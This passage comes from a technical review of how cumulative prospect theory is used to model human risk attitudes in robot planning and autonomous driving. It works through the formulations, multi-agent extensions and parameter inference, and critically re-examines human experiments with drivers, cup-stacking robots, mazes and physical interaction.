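The driver at the yellow light makes one choice and learns the result within seconds, but a driver merging into heavy traffic makes many choices, each of which depends on what the driver expects to happen afterwards. A planner that predicts the merging driver's behavior must specify whether biases affect only the present choice or the later ones too.

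### Biased now and rational later

Kwon and colleagues take the simpler approach. Their planner solves an ordinary Bellman equation from the person's perspective, with no probability weighting, loss aversion or random error. It applies CPT only afterwards, to the values of the states that each of the person's current actions could lead to.

The person in this model is biased about the present step and fully rational about every later one, but when the next step comes, they are biased again. Suppose someone can take $102 now or move on to a second stage, where they choose between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130. An optimal person would gamble at the second stage, so without discounting, the Bellman equation values that stage at $104, and the model predicts that the person will probably move on. Once they get there, it predicts that they will probably take the $100, which is less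 than the $102 they turned down.

Some people may well do this, if they don't foresee their own caution, while others would foresee it and take the $102. We can't tell these two kinds of people apart in the yellow light example, because the driver has nothing left to decide after the light.

In this approach, the Bellman equation contains no CPT parameters, so the planner has to solve it only once and can then test different values of λ or γ with little extra computation.

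It also changes what counts as a loss. The value function has its kink at zero, and here its input is the value of the person's whole remaining future. Take the coin flip to win 150 or lose 100, which a person with the 1992 parameters refuses. Now suppose that 1,000 points of future reward will follow whatever they decide. The flip leads to a state worth 1,150 or one worth 900, and declining leads to one worth 1,000. All three are gains, so λ drops out:

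Flip: 0.421 · 1150^0.88 + 0.579 · 900^0.88 ≈ 438.1

Decline: 1000^0.88 ≈ 436.5

The model now predicts that the person is more likely to accept. Adding the same amount to every outcome would not change the decisions of a planner that uses expected values. *Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Network Aggregative Markov Games* (2024) points out that CPT lacks this property, called translation invariance. An engineer could restore loss aversion by subtracting the future value that the person was expecting, but would then have to guess that value in every state.

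### Biased at every step

The alternative is to put CPT inside the Bellman equation, so that the person expects to be biased later as well:

V(s) = maxₐ CPT[ R(s, a, s′) + ρ · V(s′) ]

This person takes the $102, but for a partly bad reason. The certain $100 at the second stage has a CPT value of 57.5, and the equation treats that number as dollars at the first stage. The person would therefore accept $58 now rather than wait one step for a certain $100, even with no risk and no discounting. Applying the value function's curve again at every step has the same effect as extreme impatience. Converting each stage's value back into dollars before moving to the previous stage would prevent this.

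Probability weights compound too. A 25% chance of a prize has a weight of 29% if the model treats it as one event. If the model treats it as two coin flips that the person must win in a row, each flip has a weight of 42%, and the two together have a weight of only 18%. The prediction therefore depends on how finely the modeller divides time.

A third possibility is that the person evaluates a whole plan at the start. Suppose they have a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where they can choose between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $45. At the start, planning to gamble gives them a 20% chance of $45, which CPT ranks above the 25% chance of $30 they would get by planning to take the certain amount. If they reach the second stage, CPT ranks the certain $30 higher, so they abandon the plan. An AI system that predicts from the whole plan will therefore be right only about people who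 can't change their choice at the second stage.

The same issue arises with other measures of risk. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, people pump up a simulated balloon for rewards that they lose if it bursts. *Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)* models their choices with conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes. One version of the model fixes the person's sensitivity to risk at the first choice, and the other applies it anew at each step.

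Engineers sometimes use CPT to define the machine's own goals rather than to model people. *Deep CPT-RL* describes a simulated robot trained to maximise CPT value as it moves through a crowd. The robot had fewer bad outcomes and was slightly slower. This result concerns how cautious a robot should be and doesn't show whether the people around it follow CPT.

### People who anticipate each other

In the simplest version of Kwon and colleagues' model, the person assumes that the robot acts at random. Real drivers don't expect each other to act at random, and they know that others have expectations about them. The classical way to handle these mutual expectations is to find an equilibrium, in which everyone responds as well as possible to everyone else. In games with many steps, finding one is normally NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

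Level-k reasoning cuts the regress short. A level-0 person does not think strategically, a level-1 person assumes that the other is at level 0, and a level-2 person assumes that the other is at level 1. A computer can solve for level 1, use the answer to solve for level 2, and so on. Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020), in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, combined this scheme with CPT at every step. (A Markov game is a Markov decision process with more than one agent.) The only risk in their game is what the other person will do. If b is the other person's action and π(b) is its decision weight, the value for a person at level k is

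Vₖ(s) = maxₐ Σ π(b) · [ R(s, a, b) + ρ · Vₖ(s′) ]^α

The probabilities used to compute π(b) come from the policy of a person at level k − 1. The noisy-rational formula with β = 1 then turns action values into choice probabilities.

Applying an ordinary Bellman equation repeatedly works because each round shrinks the remaining error. CPT could break that guarantee, but Tian and colleagues prove that the method still converges if every one-step reward is at least 1. This condition matters because the slope of x^α is at most α when x is 1 or more but grows without limit as x approaches zero. Under this condition, if two value estimates differ by at most ε, one round leaves them at most α · ρ · ε apart.

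This condition removes loss aversion from the model. With the reference point at zero and every reward at least 1, every outcome is a gain, so λ never appears. Even a collision is a gain of 1, only smaller than the others. If losses were included, the slope one point below zero would be 2.25 · 0.88 ≈ 1.98 at the 1992 parameters, so the same proof would fail, though the method might still converge in a particular game. An engineer cannot avoid the problem by adding a constant to lift all the penalties above 1, because under CPT that changes how the person behaves, as it did with the 1,000 points.

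Tian and colleagues ran their test in a simulated room that two people leave by different doors while avoiding obstacles and each other. They stopped at level 2, citing psychological evidence that most people reason no further. Their level-0 person tends to give way, so a level-1 person expects the other to yield and pushes ahead, and a level-2 person expects the other to push ahead and holds back. They ran 100 simulations for each pairing and counted a success when both people got out without colliding or getting stuck. Without CPT, two level-1 people did worst, and a level-1 person paired with a level-2 person did best because the level-2 person's expectation was correct.

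Adding CPT helped the pushy pair and hurt the other two. With the weighting parameter γ set to 0.5, a 90% chance that the other person yields gets a weight of only 59%, and a 10% chance gets a weight of 20%. The level-1 people became less sure that the other would yield, so they were more careful. The level-2 people became too hopeful and collided more often. The same distortion can therefore make an encounter safer or more dangerous, depending on what each person believes about the other. A car that models a driver's risk attitude but gets their depth of reasoning wrong may misjudge whether the distortion makes the driver more or less careful.

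### Recovering the parameters from behaviour

Tian and colleagues also ran the model backwards. From 100 recorded pairs of paths, their algorithm had to find 25 reward weights and the value of γ for each person, without knowing anyone's reasoning level. (Reward inference in general is the subject of a later section.)

Searching over whole-number levels and continuous parameters at once was infeasible. The algorithm therefore keeps a probability for each level and updates it after every move by Bayes' rule:

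P(k | moves so far) ∝ πₖ(s, a) · P(k | earlier moves)

Here πₖ(s, a) is the probability that a person at level k would make the observed move. The algorithm averages over the levels and adjusts the rewards and γ step by step to make the recorded moves more probable. These adjustments require derivatives, which the maximum in the Bellman equation does not always have, so the algorithm replaces it with a smooth approximation:

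max(x₁, x₂, …) ≈ (x₁^100 + x₂^100 + …)^(1/100)

It identified the reasoning level correctly for 86% of one agent's paths and 92% of the other's. The inferred rewards had an average correlation of 0.88 with the true ones. A standard maximum-entropy method that assumed no risk sensitivity reached 0.54.

This comparison is much less informative than it looks. The recorded people were simulated using the same model that the algorithm assumed, including the form of the weighting function. The standard method also lacked level-k reasoning, and it learned each person's rewards separately while treating the other person's path as known in advance, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from CPT.

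The inverse algorithm also needs a stricter condition than the forward one:

α · ρ · R_max / R_min^(2 − α) < 1

R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest one-step rewards. In the experiment, α was 0.7 and R_min, the reward for a collision, was 1. If the discount factor were 0.9, the proof would apply only if R_max were at most 1.59. The difference between a road accident and a clear road is much larger than that, so the proof doesn't cover the cases where an engineer would most want it. Tian and colleagues name learning from real driving data as future work.

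### A partner whose bias is unknown

A robot that meets a new person has no recorded paths to learn from. Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, propose a framework for working with a partner of unknown risk sensitivity. In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others.

The first step is to work out how different kinds of partner would behave. In a workshop paper printed in *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, Smith and Zhang do this with a variant of Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of how good each action is in each state. Ordinary Q-learning moves the estimate a little towards the result of each observed step. A single result has no probability to distort, so Smith and Zhang use all the possible next states and their probabilities:

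Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + ℓ · ( CPT[ r + ρ · V(s′) ] − Q(s, a) )

The learning rate ℓ sets the size of each adjustment. Combining this rule with level-k reasoning and training over a range of CPT parameters produces policies for many kinds of partner without any human data. Unlike ordinary Q-learning, this method requires the transition probabilities.

The machine can then judge a partner by their actions. Bayes' rule works for risk attitudes just as it does for reasoning levels. Consider again the invented driver who can stop at a cost of $35 or risk a 5% chance of a $500 ticket. The noisy-rational model puts the chance of accelerating at 73%, and the risk-aware model puts it at 31%. A self-driving car that considers both models equally likely expects the driver to accelerate with a probability of 52%. In the earlier example, turning was worthwhile below 50%, so the car waits. Suppose it then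 sees the driver stop at one such light. The probability of the risk-aware model rises to

0.69 / (0.69 + 0.27) ≈ 72%

and the predicted chance of accelerating at the next light falls to 43%. The car now turns. After three stops in a row, the risk-aware model has a probability of about 94%.

Bayes' rule only compares the models on the list. If this driver stops because of curved utility, which is not on the list, the car will rate it just as likely that they overweight small probabilities as it would if they did.

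A longer list reduces that danger but requires more computation. Five possible values for each of α, λ, γ and δ make 625 kinds of person, and a planner that puts CPT inside the Bellman equation has to solve the equation for each kind at each reasoning level. The number of states also grows quickly as people are added. Two people on a grid of 25 squares have 625 joint positions, and three have 15,625. However, *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics*, by Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, shows that a class of equilibria becomes tractable to compute when the agents are risk-averse and imperfectly rational, so bias itself isn't always the obstacle. CPT is harder to handle than plain risk aversion because it combines caution with risk-seeking.

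In simulations, Smith and Zhang found that an agent using their framework coordinated better with a partner of unknown risk sensitivity than one that assumed the partner was rational. They report significant improvements in team performance, smoothness of collaboration, respect for the partner's risk preferences, and predictability. The partners were also simulated, so the gains show what is possible when people behave like one of the candidate models.

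Smith and Zhang's workshop paper tests what happens when a robot has the wrong model of its partner's attitude to risk. They trained one robot policy for risk-averse partners and another for risk-seeking partners, then paired each with the right or the wrong kind of person. The analysis covered 38 people, who each played seven pursuit games with a robot teammate. With the wrong policy, teams earned less reward, completed fewer tasks, and took longer to finish their games. People also rated the robot less trustworthy, and their trust fell over time. When the robot had the wrong model, teams with a risk-averse person took more risks, and teams with a risk-seeking person took fewer. Simulated pairs showed the same losses in performance.

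Smith and Zhang could not assign people a risk attitude, so they induced one by telling some participants to expect a high chance of a large penalty and others a low chance of a small one. They excluded eight people who did not respond as intended. Caution is rational for someone who expects a large penalty, so the experiment shows the harm of misjudging how cautious a partner is, whatever the reason for their caution. It doesn't test whether CPT describes that partner. It also compares only a right model with a wrong one, so it doesn't show whether a wrong model of someone's bias is worse than assuming they are rational, which is the choice a robot faces when it has just met someone.

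### When the person is an opponent

Unlike partners, opponents often do not want to be predictable. Suppose a person can choose a safe option that pays $74 or a risky one that pays $130 unless a machine inspects it. The machine scores a point if it inspects a risky choice or leaves a safe one alone.

| | Machine does not inspect | Machine inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Person plays safe | $74 for the person, 1 point for the machine | $74 for the person, 0 points |
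| Person takes the risk | $130 for the person, 0 points | $0 for the person, 1 point |

No pair of fixed actions is stable. If the person always plays safe, the machine stops inspecting. The person then takes the risk, and the machine starts inspecting again. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. If the person maximises expected dollars, then in equilibrium they take the risk half the time and the machine skips the inspection 57% of the time. At that rate the risky option is worth $74 on average, the same as the safe option, so the person has no reason to prefer either.

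Under CPT, people may mind very much. An 80% chance of $130 is worth the same to a person with the 1992 parameters as a certain $74, about 44 units of value. So this person is indifferent when the machine skips 80% of inspections. But if they toss a coin to decide, they face a 40% chance of $130, a 50% chance of $74 and a 10% chance of nothing:

0.370 · 72.5 + 0.342 · 44 ≈ 41.9

The coin toss is worse than either action alone, because the 10% chance of nothing has a weight of 29%. No other random mixture is as good as the better of the two actions. The person will therefore always pick one action outright, the machine will respond, and the cycle starts again. This game has no Nash equilibrium. (Matching pennies, the textbook game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't, keeps its equilibrium, because with only two results a mixture just changes the chance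 of winning.)

*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) uses a fix from Phillip Leclerc's 2014 thesis called an equilibrium in beliefs. It treats the probabilities as one player's beliefs about the other, so neither player has to randomize. In the inspection game, the machine believes that the person is equally likely to take either action, and the person, who is indifferent between them, picks one. Formally, each player's strategy must be an average of best responses but need not be a best response itself. Leclerc proved that every finite game has such an equilibrium, provided that the reference points stay within fixed bounds and change continuously with the players' strategies.

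In this equilibrium the machine inspects 20% of the time, compared with 43% against a person who maximises expected dollars. A machine that ignored the person's bias would therefore inspect at more than twice the equilibrium rate. The bias changes how often the machine inspects, but the person still chooses each action half the time.

Waldner and colleagues then simulated learning agents in seven games with two actions per player. The AI agents maximised expected reward. A "learning human" estimated ordinary values from experience and applied CPT only when choosing, much like the person in Kwon and colleagues' model. Each run lasted 50,000 steps. When the agents could not remember earlier rounds, an AI facing a learning human produced these results:

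| Game | What each player wants | AI against a learning human |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | To defect, though both would gain from cooperating | Both defected |
| Matching pennies | To be unpredictable | The AI strayed from an even mix and earned less |
| Stag hunt | To cooperate, if the other will | Both cooperated, except under one rule for the reference point |
| Battle of the sexes | To coordinate, on their own favourite | The learning human mostly gave way |
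| Chicken | To go straight while the other swerves | The learning human earned more under two of three reference rules |

Neither side had a consistent advantage. When the agents could remember the last two rounds of matching pennies, some chose one action nine times as often as the other, but the rewards stayed almost equal. Waldner and colleagues say they did not aim to predict how real people and AI systems will behave.

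Some of the other results have simpler explanations than prospect theory. The study also included an "aware human" agent, which knows the payoffs and assumes that its opponent will respond optimally to whatever it does. In chicken, two of these agents drove straight at each other forever, each losing 10 points per round. The agent compares only payoffs it treats as certain, and any increasing value function ranks those in the same order, so an expected-utility agent with the same assumption would crash too.

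Crawford's counterexample is a game that was meant to show that an equilibrium can disappear. With the payoffs that Waldner and colleagues list, however, each player has one action that gives a higher payoff whatever the other does, so the ordinary equilibrium consists of fixed actions. Every pairing settled on fixed actions, which they count as confirmation, but the ordinary equilibrium predicts the same result, and two AI agents also reached it. In another game, named after the economist Jack Ochs, they list the ordinary equilibrium with the two players' probabilities swapped. With the order corrected, some runs they describe as pathological ended close to that equilibrium.

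The reference point had a clearer effect. Waldner and colleagues tried setting it to a running average of the agent's own payoffs, a running average of the opponent's, or the value the agent expected from its current position. In the stag hunt without memory, an AI and a learning human cooperated under the first two rules and earned 3 points each. Under the third, they both played safe and earned 1 each. In the battle of the sexes, the learning human gave way completely under the third rule, but under the other two it held out about 10% of the time and earned almost nothing in those rounds. Waldner and colleagues attribute this to diminishing sensitivity, because both options were so far above the reference point that the human valued them almost equally. A planner has to pick such a rule for every step of every interaction, and CPT gives no grounds for preferring one to another.

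## Experiments with drivers and robot partners

Most of the people in those games were simulated by computer programs. Kwon and colleagues tested their risk-aware model on real people, in a survey about the yellow light and in a task where a robot arm helped people stack cups.

### The yellow-light survey

The researchers surveyed 30 people from the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants answered the rental-car question, in which accelerating risks a $500 ticket and stopping costs a late fee. The light turned red either 5% or 95% of the time. Some questions stated this percentage, others gave a record of earlier cars (for example, that the light had turned red for 19 of the last 380 that accelerated), and the rest said only that the light would turn red "with some probability". Participants answered first with an eight-second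 limit and then without one.

In every version, most people chose to stop. According to the researchers, stopping was optimal when the light turned red 95% of the time but not when it turned red 5% of the time. When the expected rewards were far apart, 93% of people's choices were optimal, so they were not answering carelessly.

Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to the shares of people who stopped and accelerated, and measured the KL divergence between each model's predictions and those shares. They reported the logarithm of the divergence, where lower scores mean closer predictions. The risk-aware model averaged −5.7 and the noisy-rational model −3.3, so the risk-aware model's typical divergence was about 11 times smaller. Its advantage came from the questions with a 5% chance of a red light. At 95%, the two models did equally well.

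This result was almost inevitable because the noisy-rational model could not predict a share above 50%, while the risk-aware model could match any share. The researchers also scored both models on the same answers they had used to fit them. In a follow-up, they simulated drivers who accelerated even though the light turned red 95% of the time, and the risk-aware model fitted these drivers better too. The follow-up provides no evidence that real drivers behave this way.

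Kwon and colleagues do not report the late fee, so it is unclear whether the survey supports CPT itself. Accelerating is optimal at 5% and stopping is optimal at 95% only if the fee is between $25 and $475. With the median parameters from 1992, CPT predicts that people stop at 5% only if the fee is below about $41. Most people stopped at 5%, but if the fee was $100, standard CPT predicts that most would accelerate.

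People may also have had reasons to stop that the reward function left out, such as points on their licence or the danger of a crash. Suppose the late fee was $35. If these reasons added the equivalent of $200 or more to a driver's possible loss, stopping would be optimal even at a 5% chance of that loss, because 0.05 · $700 = $35. Such a driver would still accelerate when the late fee was much higher, so the 93% figure does not rule this explanation out.

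The survey mainly found that people were too cautious, which is the opposite of the danger that motivated it. Kwon and colleagues and the Stanford AI Lab post both begin with a driver who takes a risk and speeds up, while a car with a noisy-rational model predicts that the driver will stop. If a car wrongly predicted that the people in the survey would accelerate, it would wait at the junction and lose a few seconds. The survey therefore gives some reason to expect a better human model to save time, but little reason to expect it to prevent collisions.

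### Two ways to stack five cups

In the second task, a person and a robot arm stacked five cups into a tower. They could build a stable tower, which never fell and earned 20 points, or an unstable one, which took less work and earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time. A collapsed tower earned nothing. The robot had to predict which tower the person wanted so that it would not reach for the same cup as the person.

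The unstable tower has an expected value of 0.20 · 105 = 21 points, only one more than the stable tower. The stable tower is therefore suboptimal in points, but a very small dislike of failure would reverse the order. If watching a tower collapse bothers someone as much as losing 1.25 points, the 80% chance of collapse lowers the unstable tower's expected value for them by one point, and the two towers are equally good.

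Kwon and colleagues first ran the task as an online survey with 50 people, 36 from Mechanical Turk and 14 from Stanford. Participants learned the rewards and watched five videos of each tower. The stable tower stood in all five of its videos, and the unstable tower stood in one of five. Participants strongly preferred the stable tower. The Stanford AI Lab post gives a figure of 84% for the preliminary studies.

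The noisy-rational model scored −1.3 and the risk-aware model −8.7. If 84% of people chose the stable tower, predicting a coin toss would give a divergence of 0.25 nats and a score of about −1.4, so the noisy-rational model did about as well as a coin toss, which was the best it could do. The risk-aware model's score means its prediction was within one percentage point of the observed share. But a share based on 50 people has a standard error of about five points, so much of that precision came from fitting chance variation.

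The statistical tests make the evidence look stronger than it is. For the comparison among online participants, the paper reports t(29) = −13.1. The number in brackets is the degrees of freedom, and in a paired comparison like this it would normally be 49, one less than the number of people. A footnote to the driving survey explains that the researchers used a sampling algorithm to draw 30 sets of model parameters that fitted the answers, and treated each set as a separate measurement. (The driving survey's t(239) fits this reading, because eight of its conditions stated the odds, and 8 · 30 = 240.) The tests therefore show that the difference between the models does not depend on which parameter sets the algorithm happened to draw, but not how far the result would carry over to other people. Drawing a hundred times as many sets would make t about ten times larger, even with no new data from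 participants.

### Working with the real robot

Ten people from Stanford then built towers with the robot itself. Six of them had worked with it before. Each person learned from ten practice trials how often the towers fell. They then built one tower with a robot that used the noisy-rational model and one with a robot that used the risk-aware model, and the researchers balanced the order.

People built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisy-rational robot predicted that they would build the unstable one, so it often reached for the cup that the person wanted and had to change its plan. With the risk-aware robot, people finished sooner and the robot's arm travelled a shorter distance. The researchers measured safety by this distance because the robot had to take a longer path when it interfered with the person.

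Participants also felt that they worked more efficiently with the risk-aware robot. They preferred it as a partner, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. They rated it more enjoyable and better at understanding them and predicting their choices, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

In these tests, the degrees of freedom are in fact based on the number of people. The result for completion time, t(9) = 2.89, is significant at the 5% level. The result for distance, t = 2.24, falls just short of the 2.26 that a two-sided test with ten people requires. Kwon and colleagues describe it as significant at the 5% level, which is true only of a one-sided test. Their evidence on safety is therefore weaker than their evidence on speed.

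The experiment shows that a robot is more useful when it guesses the right tower, but it didn't need CPT to do so. A robot that predicted whatever most people had chosen online would have made the same guess. The noisy-rational robot was also a weak baseline. Its human model, once fitted to choices like these, gives nearly even odds, and a robot that acted on those odds might have waited to see which cup the person reached for.

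### What standard CPT predicts for the cups

The paper does not check whether CPT with its usual parameters predicts the choice of tower. With α = 0.88 and γ = 0.61, the values are

V(stable) = 20^0.88 ≈ 14.0

V(unstable) = w(0.20) · 105^0.88 ≈ 0.261 · 60.1 ≈ 15.7

The unstable tower is worth as much to this person as about 23 certain points. Standard CPT therefore predicts that most people build the unstable tower, the opposite of what they did. The task has no losses, so loss aversion cannot change the prediction. Kwon and colleagues' rescaling of the decision weights has no effect either, because the weights already add up to 1.

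The risk-aware model matched the choices because the researchers let its parameters vary. The prediction flips if α is below about 0.81, or if the weight on a 20% chance is below about 23%. The cup experiment therefore does not refute CPT, but it gives the theory little support either, because CPT can predict either tower after a small adjustment.

CPT predicts the wrong choice here because of its probability weighting. If people weighted the 20% chance correctly, the unstable tower would have a value of 0.20 · 60.1 ≈ 12.0, and they would prefer the stable one. The slight curve of the value function is enough to produce the observed majority, and expected utility with a curved utility function can also produce it. Kwon and colleagues compared their model only with a noisy-rational model whose rewards were in points, so their results cannot distinguish a bias from ordinary risk aversion.

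The way people learned the odds may explain why the 1992 weights fail here. Those weights describe how people treat stated probabilities, and people who learn from experience often seem to give rare outcomes less weight. In the laboratory, bad luck in the practice trials could have contributed. A person who tried the unstable tower five times had a 33% chance of never seeing it stand. Bad luck can't explain the online result, because everyone there saw exactly one success in five. For learning from experience to explain that result, participants would have to give an observed frequency of 20% less weight than a stated 20%, and researchers disagree about whether people do this.

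### A better test in the appendix

The strongest evidence for CPT in the paper comes from a smaller study in its appendix. Seventeen people played two maze games in which they collected rewards on the way to a goal. Each game had two grids with the same walls but different rewards. Players could see both grids and knew they had a 95% chance of being in the first and a 5% chance of being in the second. They had two minutes per game, too little time to calculate the best route exactly.

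The researchers fitted each model to a person's moves in one game and used it to predict the same person's moves in the other. The risk-aware model predicted the new moves better, by a statistically significant margin. This is the paper's only test in which extra flexibility could have hurt the risk-aware model, because a model that fits random quirks in one game will usually do worse in the next.

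The players' choices also resemble the fourfold pattern. In the test maze, 12 of the 17 gave up a certain 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, although the gamble's expected value is only 1.25. CPT with the 1992 parameters predicts this choice, because it values the gamble at 0.132 · 17.0 ≈ 2.2 and the certain reward at 1.8. In another choice, 15 of the 17 took a route that gave about 0.9 points over one that gave 1.6 but had a 5% chance of losing 10. The second route had the higher expected value, but CPT gives it a negative value.

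A concave utility function can explain the second choice but not the first, since it never leads anyone to give up expected value to gamble. The maze study therefore provides some evidence for probability weighting that the cup study does not. The players had read the odds rather than experienced them, so the two studies differ roughly as we would expect from research on description and experience. But 17 people and one test game provide limited evidence for a human model.

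### Choosing a path through a risky shop

In a larger study, *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*, Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023) surveyed 82 people from a university campus, most of them engineers. Participants imagined that they were shopping for a delivery service in a grocery shop during the COVID-19 pandemic. They chose between a fast path past several sick customers, a slow path past almost none, and one in between. Over nine trials, the researchers varied how ill the customers were and how likely they were to cough on the shopper.

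The team compared the chosen paths with the predictions of expected risk, conditional value at risk and CPT. They concluded that CPT described people best, with an average deviation of 0.2, compared with 0.3 for conditional value at risk and 0.4 for expected risk.

However, the researchers defined error in a way that guaranteed CPT's would be no larger than the other models'. They calculated how far each person's choices deviated from three patterns, which they called expected, risk-averse and risk-insensitive. CPT can produce all three, so they defined its error as the smallest of the three deviations. The error for conditional value at risk was the smaller of the first two, and the error for expected risk was the first. The risk-insensitive pattern, which only CPT can produce, had an average deviation of 0.3 by itself, the same as the risk-averse pattern. The study is better evidence that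 people differ than that CPT describes them best, since people's average choices ranged from always taking the slow path to always taking the fast one.

Participants in the study also rated statements such as "I enjoy taking risks in most aspects of my life", but their ratings had no detectable relation to the paths they chose. Engineers who hope to measure risk attitudes with a questionnaire may therefore get misleading results.

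### Pushing against a robot

A person holding a robot has to weigh effort as well as points. In *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) report a pilot study with ten people at the University of Melbourne. Each person held a robot's handle and had half a second to reach a target 25 cm ahead. The robot either helped by moving straight towards the target or pushed the handle to the left. Before each reach, the person could relax and hope for help, or press to the right in case the robot pushed left.

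A screen showed the probability of a push, which was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% and stayed the same throughout a block of reaches. A block ended after ten successes, and each person went through all five probabilities twice. The researchers adjusted the push to each person's strength, so that resisting it was tiring but manageable.

Five of the ten people nearly always pressed to the right, whatever the screen showed. The other five pressed to the right more often as a push became more likely. When the chance of a push was 10%, people in this second group pressed to the right in less than 10% of reaches. When it was 90%, more than half of them pressed to the right in more than 90% of reaches. Lin and colleagues interpret this as underestimating small probabilities and overestimating large ones, and call it broadly consistent with CPT.

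That interpretation has two problems. CPT says that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, which is the opposite. The comparison itself is also wrong, because someone who judges a probability of 10% correctly has no reason to press to the right in 10% of reaches. In the researchers' own model, a success is worth 1, a failure −1 and the effort of pressing costs C. Without any distortion of the probability P, pressing is better by

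2P − C

If C is 1, an optimal person never presses when P is below 50% and always presses when P is above 50%. A noisy-rational person with β = 3 presses in 8% of reaches at P = 10% and in 92% at P = 90%. Random error without any bias therefore produces the pattern that Lin and colleagues attribute to distorted probabilities.

The people who always pressed may not have been biased either. A failed reach did not count towards the ten successes, so relaxing meant more reaches. Someone who always relaxes, and fails whenever the robot pushes, needs an average of 10/(1 − P) reaches to finish a block, which is about 11 at P = 10%, 20 at 50% and 100 at 90%. Pressing every time is sensible for someone who finds it easy. One participant said they cared only about succeeding and did not mind the extra effort. Another trusted themselves more than the robot.

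A logistic regression with two parameters and no psychological theory fitted the choices about as well as CPT, which has four. The CPT parameters also changed considerably when the fitting procedure started from different values. For two of the five people who responded to the odds, the fitted curve bent the opposite way from usual, giving small probabilities less weight. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that CPT is the best model, and they plan a larger study that varies the probabilities from one reach to the next.

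The pilot showed most clearly that people differed in how often they pressed. When the chance of a push was 10%, a robot that used the average of the ten people would predict that its partner would press in a little under half of reaches. Half of the people pressed more often than that, and the other half hardly ever pressed.

A robot may also change the attitude to risk that it is meant to predict. Wille, Wiese and Pérez-Osorio (2026), in *Risk-Taking Behavior in Human-Robot Teams*, had people play a version of the Balloon Analogue Risk Task alone or with the humanoid robot NAO. People took more risks with the robot than alone. Those who competed against it burst fewer balloons and scored more, while those who collaborated with it took more risks without a similar gain. A robot that measured people's caution while they worked alone could therefore underestimate the risks they would take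 with it.

### Recorded driving

*Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2019) fitted CPT to recorded driving rather than survey answers, using 67 encounters at a roundabout. In each, a driver about to enter could merge in front of a car already on the roundabout or wait for it to pass.

Their method has three steps. It first learns how much drivers value speed, smooth movement and distance from other cars, using recordings in which the driver had no such decision to make. It then calculates the value of waiting, of merging when the other car gives way, and of starting to merge but having to brake. The probability that the other car gives way comes from the two arrival times:

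P(gives way) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ_merging − τ_other))

Here τ is the number of seconds each car needs to reach the point where their paths cross. The last step fits α and γ to the drivers' decisions.

The CPT model predicted 95.45% of decisions correctly, compared with 81.82% for a simple rule that used only the formula above to predict who would go first. These percentages match 21 and 18 correct predictions out of 22, or a multiple of those numbers, so with 67 encounters the difference is between three and nine drivers.

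A neural network reached 97%, but only when the researchers cut the recordings into one-second clips and shuffled them, which put clips from the same encounter in both the training and the test data. When they held out whole encounters, the network's score fell to 65%. The CPT model needed much less data than the network, which is an advantage for rare situations.

It is less clear that CPT was responsible for the improvement over the simple rule, because the CPT model also included learned estimates of what drivers value, and the rule did not. Sun and colleagues did not test a version with the same learned values and undistorted probabilities. The fitted α was 0.98, so the value function was almost a straight line, and every outcome counted as a gain, so the model had no loss aversion. It therefore differed from expected reward almost entirely through its γ of 0.67, which gives a 10% chance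 a weight of 17%. The probability being weighted is itself a guess, calculated with a formula based on arrival times. If drivers judge the chance of the other car giving way differently from the formula, the fitted γ may partly correct for that difference rather than measure a bias.

Other researchers have applied prospect theory to how drivers follow the car ahead. Hamdar, Mahmassani and Treiber (2015), in *From behavioral psychology to acceleration modeling*, fitted a model with a prospect-theory value function to recorded traffic and reproduced realistic traffic patterns, including the breakdown of smooth flow into congestion. *A behavioral microeconomic foundation for car-following models* compares a prospect-theory utility function with alternatives, which the roundabout study does not do.

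CPT has not become the standard way to model drivers. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, still cite the roundabout study as a main example of the approach. They list three weaknesses of CPT: its parameters are hard to estimate from driving data, it only models single decisions, and it does not account for how a choice develops over time.

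Drift-diffusion models predict when a driver will decide as well as what they will do. In these models, the driver gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one action. Timing matters at a junction because a late decision can be the most dangerous kind.

The most accurate recent predictions of whether drivers will stop at a yellow light come from *VISTA-DZ* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which covers the stretch of road where drivers are unsure what to do. The system combines data from the car's last three seconds before the light turns yellow with a written profile of the driver's habits, which an AI model produces from earlier recordings. It uses no payoffs or odds. In a driving simulator, it predicted 93% of decisions to stop or go correctly, and 90% for drivers whose recordings it had not trained on. The team also recorded 172 approaches by six drivers in real cars, and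 found that predictions for real roads were most reliable when the training data included some of these.

That success shows that a car can predict drivers well from distance, speed and habit, which it can observe, without information about the late fee or how a driver judges the odds. It does not rule out bias in the drivers.

### What a decisive study would need

Some claims about risk-aware robots have not yet been tested with people. Smith and Zhang's evidence that a robot can adapt to a partner of unknown risk sensitivity comes from simulated partners. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a robot learned simulated users' preferences more accurately when the users followed CPT and the robot assumed they did. The researchers leave tests with people to future work.

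| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Most people sometimes choose the option with the lower expected reward | People: 30 in the driving survey, 60 with the cups, 17 in the mazes |
| A robot that guesses its partner's choice correctly saves time | People: 10 in the laboratory |
| CPT predicts a person's new choices better than expected reward does | People: 17 in the mazes |
| The risk-aware model also fits overly aggressive drivers | Simulation |
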